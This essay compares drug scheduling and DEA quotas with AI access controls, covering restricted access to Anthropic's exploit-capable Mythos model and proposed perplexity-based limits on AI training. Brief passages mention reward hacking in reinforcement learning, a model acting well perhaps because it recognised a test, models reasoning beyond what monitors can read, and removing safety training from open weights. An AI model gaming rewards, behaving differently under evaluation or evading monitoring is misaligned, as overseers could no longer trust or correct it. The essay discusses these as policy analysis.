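Researchers have learned much more about what doctors prescribed than about how patients fared. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices Among Older Breast Cancer Patients* found that among older women and men with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%. For people dying of lung cancer, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer* found no significant immediate change, only a steady decline throughout the period. That is mildly reassuring about the rule, but prescription records don't show whether patients who switched drugs, or went without, were in more pain.

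The evidence on deaths is thinner still. In their review, Usmani, Hollmann and colleagues cite one report of fewer overdose deaths involving hydrocodone but no change in age-adjusted deaths. They cite another report of a 12% rise in deaths related to oxycodone and a 32% rise in those related to codeine products between July 2013 and December 2015. That period begins more than a year before the rule, so the rule can't explain all of the increase.

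Some users may also have turned to illegal suppliers. A BMJ editorial, *Tighter prescribing regulations drive illicit opioid sales*, argues that restricting prescription opioids fails if demand stays the same. Lozano-Rojas and Ivonchyk (2023), in *Opioid epidemic & local gov finances*, report that earlier research found a rise in illegal opioids, as measured by drug arrests, and call the effects on mortality contested. Heroin and illegal fentanyl were spreading in the same years, so it is very hard to attribute a change in deaths to one prescription rule.

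The evidence of a benefit is stronger for employment. Beheshti (2023), in *The Impact of Opioids on the Labor Market*, treated the rule as a natural experiment and found that employment conditions improved in places that had relied heavily on hydrocodone. Comparing places by their earlier reliance on the drug helps rule out nationwide trends as the cause, but not trends that already differed between those places.

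### Production quotas

A schedule change limits hydrocodone by making it harder to prescribe, but DEA can also limit how much of it companies make. Every year it caps national production of each Schedule II substance, in kilograms. It then gives each factory that makes the active ingredient a share of that cap, and separately limits how much of the ingredient each tablet maker may buy. Hydrocodone itself was already in Schedule II, so these quotas applied to it before the 2014 rule.

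*Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, argues that the quota system makes shortages more likely. DEA relies heavily on past sales to forecast need, but companies can't sell more than the quota lets them make. Suppose patients need 110 kilograms of a drug and the quota is 100. Sales can't exceed 100, so the next forecast starts from 100 and leaves out the unmet need. If a fault at one factory then cuts sales to 90, the following forecast may start from 90.

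Shortages can also spread when doctors substitute one drug for another. When Adderall ran short, doctors prescribed more Concerta and Vyvanse, and those drugs ran short too because their ceilings had been set for stable demand. A 2018 law further restricts the supply of hydrocodone and four other opioids by requiring DEA to estimate how much of each drug goes to abuse and lower its ceiling accordingly.

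Quotas are a poor way to prevent abuse. A quota set well above demand doesn't limit supply. KQED reported that DEA's cut of about 25% to opioid quotas for 2017 had little effect on supply because it mostly removed an unused reserve. A tighter quota does reduce supply, but it does so for patients in pain as well as for people misusing the drug. Ruth Carter, a former senior DEA official, told the Sun Journal that "prescriptions drive the quota" and that DEA could not have controlled the opioid epidemic through quotas. By then she was a consultant to lawyers suing drug companies, and those lawyers had an interest in directing blame away from DEA.

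DEA has long denied causing drug shortages. GAO found in 2015 that the agency had missed its own deadlines for answering manufacturers' quota requests every year from 2001 to 2014. Some manufacturers blamed late decisions for shortages, but DEA rejected that claim, according to Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?*. DEA has also accused some manufacturers of hoarding unused quota. In 2024 it began releasing quotas quarterly instead of annually. This delayed production, according to LeadingAge's *DEA Reverses Schedule II Drug Production Quota Allocations*, and DEA dropped the change within months.

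In 2026 DEA attributed the problem to its limited information about manufacturers' production cycles and proposed to collect more data from them. Health economists replied in a letter published by Brookings (2026) that the main cause was DEA's complexity and delay, which left companies unable to use the quota they had. Unused quota is consistent with either explanation, because a company may be hoarding it or may have received it too late.

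The timing of DEA's latest correction supports the economists' argument. On 10 November 2026 it raised that year's ceilings for amphetamine, methylphenidate and hydromorphone to ease shortages, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications* (2026). A batch of active ingredient typically takes three to four months to make, so a company that started one on 10 November could not have finished it before manufacturing quotas reset on 1 January.

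Wosińska went further in September, proposing in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that Congress move quota-setting from DEA to FDA. FDA already estimates medical need for DEA each year, so one agency would both make the estimate and set the quota. FDA would still need a way to measure demand that the quota had not suppressed.

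## Claude Mythos: restricting a model to approved users

Doctors could still prescribe hydrocodone after the 2014 rule, though with more visits and paperwork. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more tightly, offering it only to organisations it had picked, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. By October Anthropic had moved to an application process that works much like a licensing system, but without an independent body to hear appeals.

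### What the model could do

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem.

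An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working way to use it. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Its ability to develop exploits most concerned Anthropic's testers and was a main reason for the limited release, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

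Outsiders disagreed about how far ahead the model was. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the release a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI looked at about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, since finding flaws and developing exploits are different skills.

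The model was also the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. But the simulations had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Anthropic's announcement did not cite a capability threshold from its Responsible Scaling Policy. As announced, the decision rested on the company's judgement of the danger rather than on a published threshold that outsiders could check it against.

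### The case for a head start

The same skill serves attackers and defenders, because both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Even exploits have a defensive use, since building one proves that a flaw is real. Anthropic thought attackers might gain in the short term if AI developers released such models carelessly, but expected defenders to gain in the long term by fixing bugs before new code ships.

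Anthropic restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start on fixing flaws. Withholding it from everyone would have wasted that time. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The value of restricted access therefore depends largely on how many flaws defenders fix before such models spread.

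### From chosen partners to applicants

Anthropic first gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. It estimated that, for most of these added organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

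That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large organisations. It also invites lobbying. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access.

Anthropic then separated the model's general abilities from its most dangerous ones. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos class, with filters that passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Approved partners got Mythos 5. The later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The abilities a person can use depend on whether they are approved, much as marijuana's schedule now depends on whether the seller has a medical licence.

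The US government soon overrode these arrangements. In mid-June it barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including the defenders it had vetted. About 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

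In August Anthropic began letting customers of its Claude Security product use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, without giving them direct access to the model. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes but could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model.

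### The rules since October

On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
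| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

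A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

Other criteria leave more to Anthropic's judgement. According to the earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026), the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but applicants can't easily tell how much weight each one carries.

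### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Besides giving its partners access, Anthropic used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
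| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these flaws straight to maintainers without an outside review. Outside firms had reviewed the other 1,862 first, which was less than a third of the flaws those firms had confirmed. So part of the delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw.

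VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, was harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a more detailed record on the same site. The ledger had gained 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

The ledger and the dashboard give different patch counts. VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Fixing appears slow from the dashboard's figures but almost stopped from the ledger's. Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by reconciling its own figures.

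Garrity also questioned how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Overstated ratings make it harder for volunteers to decide what to fix first.

However, VulnCheck's count leaves out much of the programme's benefit. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws partners find and fix in their own products. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

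By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. In its update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that month, Anthropic argued that the count was low because many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, and because some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also admitted that the project was adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 90-day explanation had weakened by November, since that period had ended for the earlier reports.

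In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human checking as the bottleneck and offered free scans to projects that wanted them. VulnCheck objected that the service moves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is a reason to restrict the model, because a wide release would let attackers search for the same flaws. But it also means defenders are slow to use their head start. Giving more organisations access would help most where they own the code and can fix it themselves. Volunteer projects may need money and skilled reviewers more than another scan.

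### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a wider programme, open to users who could verify their identity. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding tiers to this programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). People in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

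The two companies' policies on individual applicants have since partly reversed. Independent researchers can now apply to use Mythos under Anthropic's Defense Access. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which loosens safeguards on some models but not its most capable ones. Those require Daybreak Red, which is for organisations. When deciding whom to approve, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

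A refused applicant has little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described being refused even though they had passed the identity check and Anthropic had approved them immediately. The researcher was told that OpenAI did not support retries or appeals.

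One person's complaint doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, but OpenAI later apologised for a technical error in its verification system. After the error, it had removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to reapply. Without an appeal, a user has trouble finding out whether a refusal was a judgement or a software fault.

### DEA registration as a model

A doctor with a state licence and a DEA registration decides which patients need a controlled drug, and the DEA does not approve each prescription. The patient gets a limited supply for a particular purpose and has no access to the pharmacy's stock.

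Anthropic's system has similar layers. An approved organisation chooses which of its staff may use the model, up to the tier's limit. A security firm can also apply to use Mythos for a client, who is then in much the same position as a patient. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the client may receive only the finished work.

The systems differ most in how refusals are handled. Under the CSA, DEA must register a doctor whom a state has licensed to prescribe unless it finds, after considering factors listed in the law, that registration would be against the public interest. DEA normally has to state its grounds before refusing or revoking a registration, and the doctor can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. DEA can suspend a registration immediately if it sees an imminent danger, but the doctor gets a hearing afterwards.

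If Anthropic refuses an applicant, the applicant can apply again after seven days with better evidence. Reapplying is much faster than a hearing, and probably enough when the problem is a missing document. It is less useful when the applicant and Anthropic disagree about what counts as legitimate work, because Anthropic also decides the second application. The company also reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

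One argument for this discretion is that a private company can normally choose its customers. Another is that an attacker might use a detailed explanation of a refusal to pass the next check. But reviewers who took no part in the first decision could examine the confidential evidence without showing it to the applicant.

Independence matters here because Anthropic also sells security tools. Claude Security runs on Mythos, and other companies need Anthropic's permission to build competing products on the same model. The DEA has no such commercial interest in the drugs it controls. Industry bodies do partly decide who counts as a legitimate professional, because Anthropic accepts their certificates and accreditations. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. This involves a public authority, but the published rules don't provide for a public hearing.

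### A proposal for public tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators or an independent body set access tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and offers weak models that anyone can download. Tier 2 is for research and development and requires registration and identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. Tier 3 covers frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, with full records.

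The regulator would give a model a separate tier for its capability, its autonomy, the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these determines the result:

T = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, field tier, usage and safety tier).

A model with Tier 2 capability could therefore end up in Tier 3 if it can act for long periods without supervision. Unlike accepted medical use, which can lower a drug's schedule under the CSA, a useful purpose can't lower a model's tier.

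Under the proposal, the companies that sell access would no longer define what counts as legitimate access. But it covers how to classify models in much more detail than how to treat applicants, and it includes no way for someone who is refused to appeal. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish powerful models anyway.

### Where refused users go

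After the hydrocodone rule, many patients switched to other opioids. Security researchers who are refused access have alternatives too, including the public versions of Claude and ChatGPT, which still help with everyday work such as reviewing code. In another forum thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, users locked out of OpenAI's programme wrote that they were using Claude or expected to switch to it. These few complaints are about switching from one vetted programme to another. Such switching is fairly harmless and can correct one company's mistakes, whereas a refusal by the DEA applies across the country.

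It would be more worrying if refused applicants moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed one such model's safety training for under $200. There seem to be no published figures on how many refused applicants do this. Honest researchers who did would probably have a weaker tool, and Anthropic would lose its record of their work. An attacker might never apply for approval, so vetting protects the public only while the restricted models are much more capable than those anyone can download.

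## Measuring danger: Britain's drug rankings and the proposed perplexity limit for AI

FDA officials judge a drug's potential for abuse without a definition of the term, and Anthropic decides for itself who may use Mythos. A published number would give outsiders something to check. British scientists produced one for drugs in 2010, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, for AI. The drug score adds up sixteen kinds of harm, so it depends on how much weight each kind gets. Perplexity doesn't require a list of harms, but it misses much of what a finished model can do, and a developer could deliberately worsen its model's score.

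### How the 2010 drug score works

David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published *Drug harms in the UK* in The Lancet in 2010. For the paper, a panel of specialists spent a day scoring 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven covered harm to other people, such as injury, crime and family breakdown. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and a score of 0 meant no harm.

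The panel then gave each criterion a weight, and a drug's overall score is the weighted sum:

overall harm = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (w₁₆ × s₁₆),

where each s is the drug's score on a criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Harm to users received 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

| Drug | Overall harm | Legal status in Britain in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
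| Alcohol | 72 | Legal |
| Heroin | 55 | Class A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | Class A |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | Class A |
| Powder cocaine | 27 | Class A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Legal |
| Cannabis | 20 | Class B |
| GHB, a sedative | 19 | Class C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | Class A |

Britain's classes run from A, the strictest, to C, and the scores matched them poorly. Nutt and other colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2007 with a simpler scale from 0 to 3. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Rankings by Harm* (2011) reproduces the 2007 figures. Ecstasy, which was in class A, averages 1.09 across three kinds of harm, while anabolic steroids, which were in class C, average 1.15.

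A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose a panel scores two drugs on three criteria:

| | Deaths | Dependence | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Drug B | 30 | 40 | 90 |

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, drug A scores 40 + 18 + 4 = 62 and drug B scores 15 + 12 + 18 = 45. If the panel cares more about bystanders and uses 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, drug A scores 16 + 12 + 12 = 40 and drug B scores 6 + 8 + 54 = 68. The change in weights alone reverses the ranking.

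Alcohol's first place is harder to overturn. Its 72 points consist of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, while crack's 54 consist of 37 and 17. Dividing by the weights gives alcohol about 57 out of 100 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, against 80 and 31 for crack. If w is the weight on harm to users, the two drugs tie when

57w + 85(1 − w) = 80w + 31(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.70.

Crack would come first only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46% to about 70%. The gaps are much smaller further down the list, where a slight change of weights could swap cannabis and GHB.

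### Why a ranking can't settle the law

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson criticized both the 2010 score and the idea behind it.

Their technical complaint is that the score mixes two units, because the panel judged harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for the whole country. Tobacco and GHB each got 37 for harm to users, and tobacco's overall score of 26 was only about a third higher than GHB's, even though Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. The same confusion between total harm and harm per use affected the comparison of hydrocodone with tramadol.

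A better score could fix that, but their main objection would apply even to a perfect one. A government deciding whether to control cocaine needs to know how much harm would change if the law did, not how cocaine compares with amphetamine. Banning alcohol would not remove alcohol's harms, and it would create a black market. Some harms attributed to drugs, such as police costs and pollution from makeshift methamphetamine laboratories, come partly from the ban.

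A drug's danger can also depend on other drugs. A rule that banned every drug scoring above 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack. Some harms also multiply. Nobody would worry about a substance that caused dependence but no damage, or about a poison that nobody wanted to take, but a drug that causes both damage and dependence is far worse than the sum of the two.

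Caulkins and colleagues would replace the ranking with a table they call a harm matrix. Each column is a kind of harm. Each drug gets at least two rows, one for its harms under the present law and one for its projected harms under a different law. Policymakers would then apply their own weights to the harms.

The 2010 paper had already conceded some of this, acknowledging that it scored harms and ignored benefits, and that legal status affects many of the harms. Nutt's reply to Caulkins and colleagues appeared in the same journal under the title *Let not the best be the enemy of the good*. Politicians were already ranking drugs when they put them in classes, usually without showing how, and an explicit score at least lets a critic change a weight and recalculate. A larger panel from across the European Union later repeated the exercise and got very similar results, so the scores were not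 just one group's opinions. But drug specialists in different countries may share values that voters don't hold.

Both sides seem right about different uses of the score. It can show that a decision needs explaining, even though it can't determine which class a drug belongs in. Ecstasy's place in class A beside heroin needed more explanation than ministers gave.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

The 2010 ranking came from a committee that Nutt set up after losing his government post. He had chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's class. Ministers don't have to follow its advice, whereas DEA must initially follow HHS's scientific advice.

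Ministers had moved cannabis from class B to class C in 2004, as the council recommended. In July 2007 the government asked the council to review that classification, amid worries about stronger strains and mental illness. Most members wanted to keep the drug in class C, but the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, returned it to class B in January 2009. The next month the council recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and she rejected that too.

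Nutt had meanwhile published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. Smith rebuked him and he apologised. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed him at the end of the month, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members, including King, resigned within two weeks.

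Johnson was entitled to reject the council's advice, since choosing a drug's class involves values as well as evidence. Dismissing the chair for repeating that advice in public is harder to defend, because it gave future advisers a reason to keep quiet about the evidence. If they did, the public would find it harder to tell whether a minister was disputing the science or had other reasons for rejecting the advice.

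The government published *Principles of scientific advice to Government* in March 2010. Under the principles, advisers keep their academic freedom and may discuss their work publicly, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not prejudge advice and should explain publicly why they have rejected it. In 2011, however, Parliament dropped the requirement for the drugs council to include members from particular scientific fields.

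The principles protect advisers but don't give their advice more force. In March 2023 the council advised against bringing nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the main drug law, because the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm and the controls could burden legitimate users. Ministers made it a class C drug that November anyway, citing antisocial behaviour as well as health.

On cannabis, ecstasy and nitrous oxide, ministers chose stricter control than their scientists had recommended. They were more willing to follow advice when the council wanted tighter control, as with methamphetamine, which moved from class B to class A in 2006. Ministers did loosen control of cannabis in 2004, but that decision lasted only five years. The pattern extends beyond Britain. To illustrate the gap between scientific advice and what governments will accept, Room and Lubman (2010), in *Politics and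 science in classifying the dangers of drugs*, cite a World Health Organization committee that twice proposed looser international control of dronabinol (THC).

### What perplexity measures

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a vast amount of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and developers reward good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. To calculate it, a developer takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

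log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Its perplexity is the cube root of 64 (2 × 4 × 8), which is 4. It would get the same score if it split its probability evenly among four possible tokens each time. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2.

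On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

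His plan has each developer adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen the limit as safety methods improve. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

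Perplexity has several advantages as a limit. It can still distinguish between models that answer every question on an exam correctly. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a measure of training compute misses. That advantage matters more now because, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law begins to apply.

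But the number doesn't inherently correspond to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat people at predicting the next token, so a model can far outperform humans on this measure while being much worse than them at most work. It is also unclear in advance what a given score means. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 is therefore an informed guess about when to worry, and a limit would have to rest on similar guesses.

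### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI for releasing the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The fullest press account of these drawbacks is a Chinese article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

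His first objection is that loss does not register what a model gains from RL. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is stronger) | Capability score (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

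In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress if developers could still improve everything else. Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. That could still give people useful time, but the real slowdown might well be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

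Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the limit. Once loss becomes a limit, they have a reason to keep it high, and they can do so easily. They could change how they finish pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from the training data. The finished model might be just as strong after RL, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't choose models by pretraining loss. To look weaker on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than to catch these changes to training.

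The third objection is about safety. If developers are not allowed to strengthen pretraining, they may instead apply much more RL to a smaller model. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores by undesirable means. Four recent Claude models went through later training together, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. Misconduct scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

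This is the weakest of his three arguments. Four models from one company are very little evidence, and Kaplan admitted that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test. Stronger pretraining also carries a danger, because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without it. Kaplan accepted this but expected the monitoring models to get stronger too. No published evidence settles which danger is greater.

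In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes a further worry from Anthropic's post, that developers held at a limit could spend the wait discovering better training methods and then move quickly once the limit loosened.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to these points in detail. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki defended perplexity by arguing that benchmarks, the usual alternative, are open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). That doesn't answer Kaplan's charge that perplexity can also be gamed. But OpenAI could fairly answer the first objection by noting that Pachocki had proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan's table is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but much weaker against a limit in which loss is one of several triggers.

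### Two scales that nobody can compare

Outsiders can't yet tell from the two companies' numbers which is ahead. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to about 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225, but each company tests its models on its own private code, and the figures are on different scales. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes per-token scores. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

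An independent evaluator could fix much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and calculating loss per character instead of per token. Both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Until an evaluator runs such tests, a "common limit" would in practice be a separate limit for each company, measured by that company.

### Where the weights went

The drug panel had to publish its weights, and critics went straight for them. Perplexity seems to avoid the problem because it has only one ingredient. But it is an average over tokens, so whoever picks the test text decides what counts. Take two invented models:

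| | Loss on code | Loss on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On a test that is 90% code, model A scores 0.75 and model B 0.78, so A looks stronger because lower scores are better. On a test that is half biology, A scores 0.95 and B 0.70, so B looks stronger. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want the second test, but OpenAI's test consists of code. The choice of text may matter less than this example suggests, since Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and mixed data. Still, only OpenAI can rerun its test with different text, while anyone can recalculate the 2010 drug ranking with different weights.

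AI developers can change their behaviour to get a better perplexity score, much as chemists altered fentanyl to stay outside the law. The drug score has an advantage here, because a drug such as heroin can't respond to being ranked. Perplexity may work well while researchers only observe it, but stop working once regulators use it to decide whether a company can train its next model. Its record so far, including the jump in mathematics at about 0.76, comes from years when no company had a reason to distort it. This makes perplexity more useful as an early warning than as a legal limit.

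Kaplan's third objection resembles the best argument Caulkins and colleagues made about drugs. They wanted governments to compare the same drug under different laws, because the law changes what people do. A limit on pretraining would likewise change how developers build models, so figures reported without a limit are a poor guide to how dangerous models would be under one.

His remedy is also similar to theirs. He would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of a company's research done by AI. Like the harm matrix, this shows several kinds of danger and is harder to game by manipulating one number. Someone must still decide what to do when the measures disagree. Of GPT-4.5 and o3, for example, one is more dangerous by loss and the other by the capability index. Developers could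 agree to stop at whichever limit a model reaches first, which is simple and cautious but would sometimes hold back a model because of its least reliable score. Or they could leave the decision to a panel, which would have to weigh the measures against each other, as Nutt's panel did, and should publish its weights.

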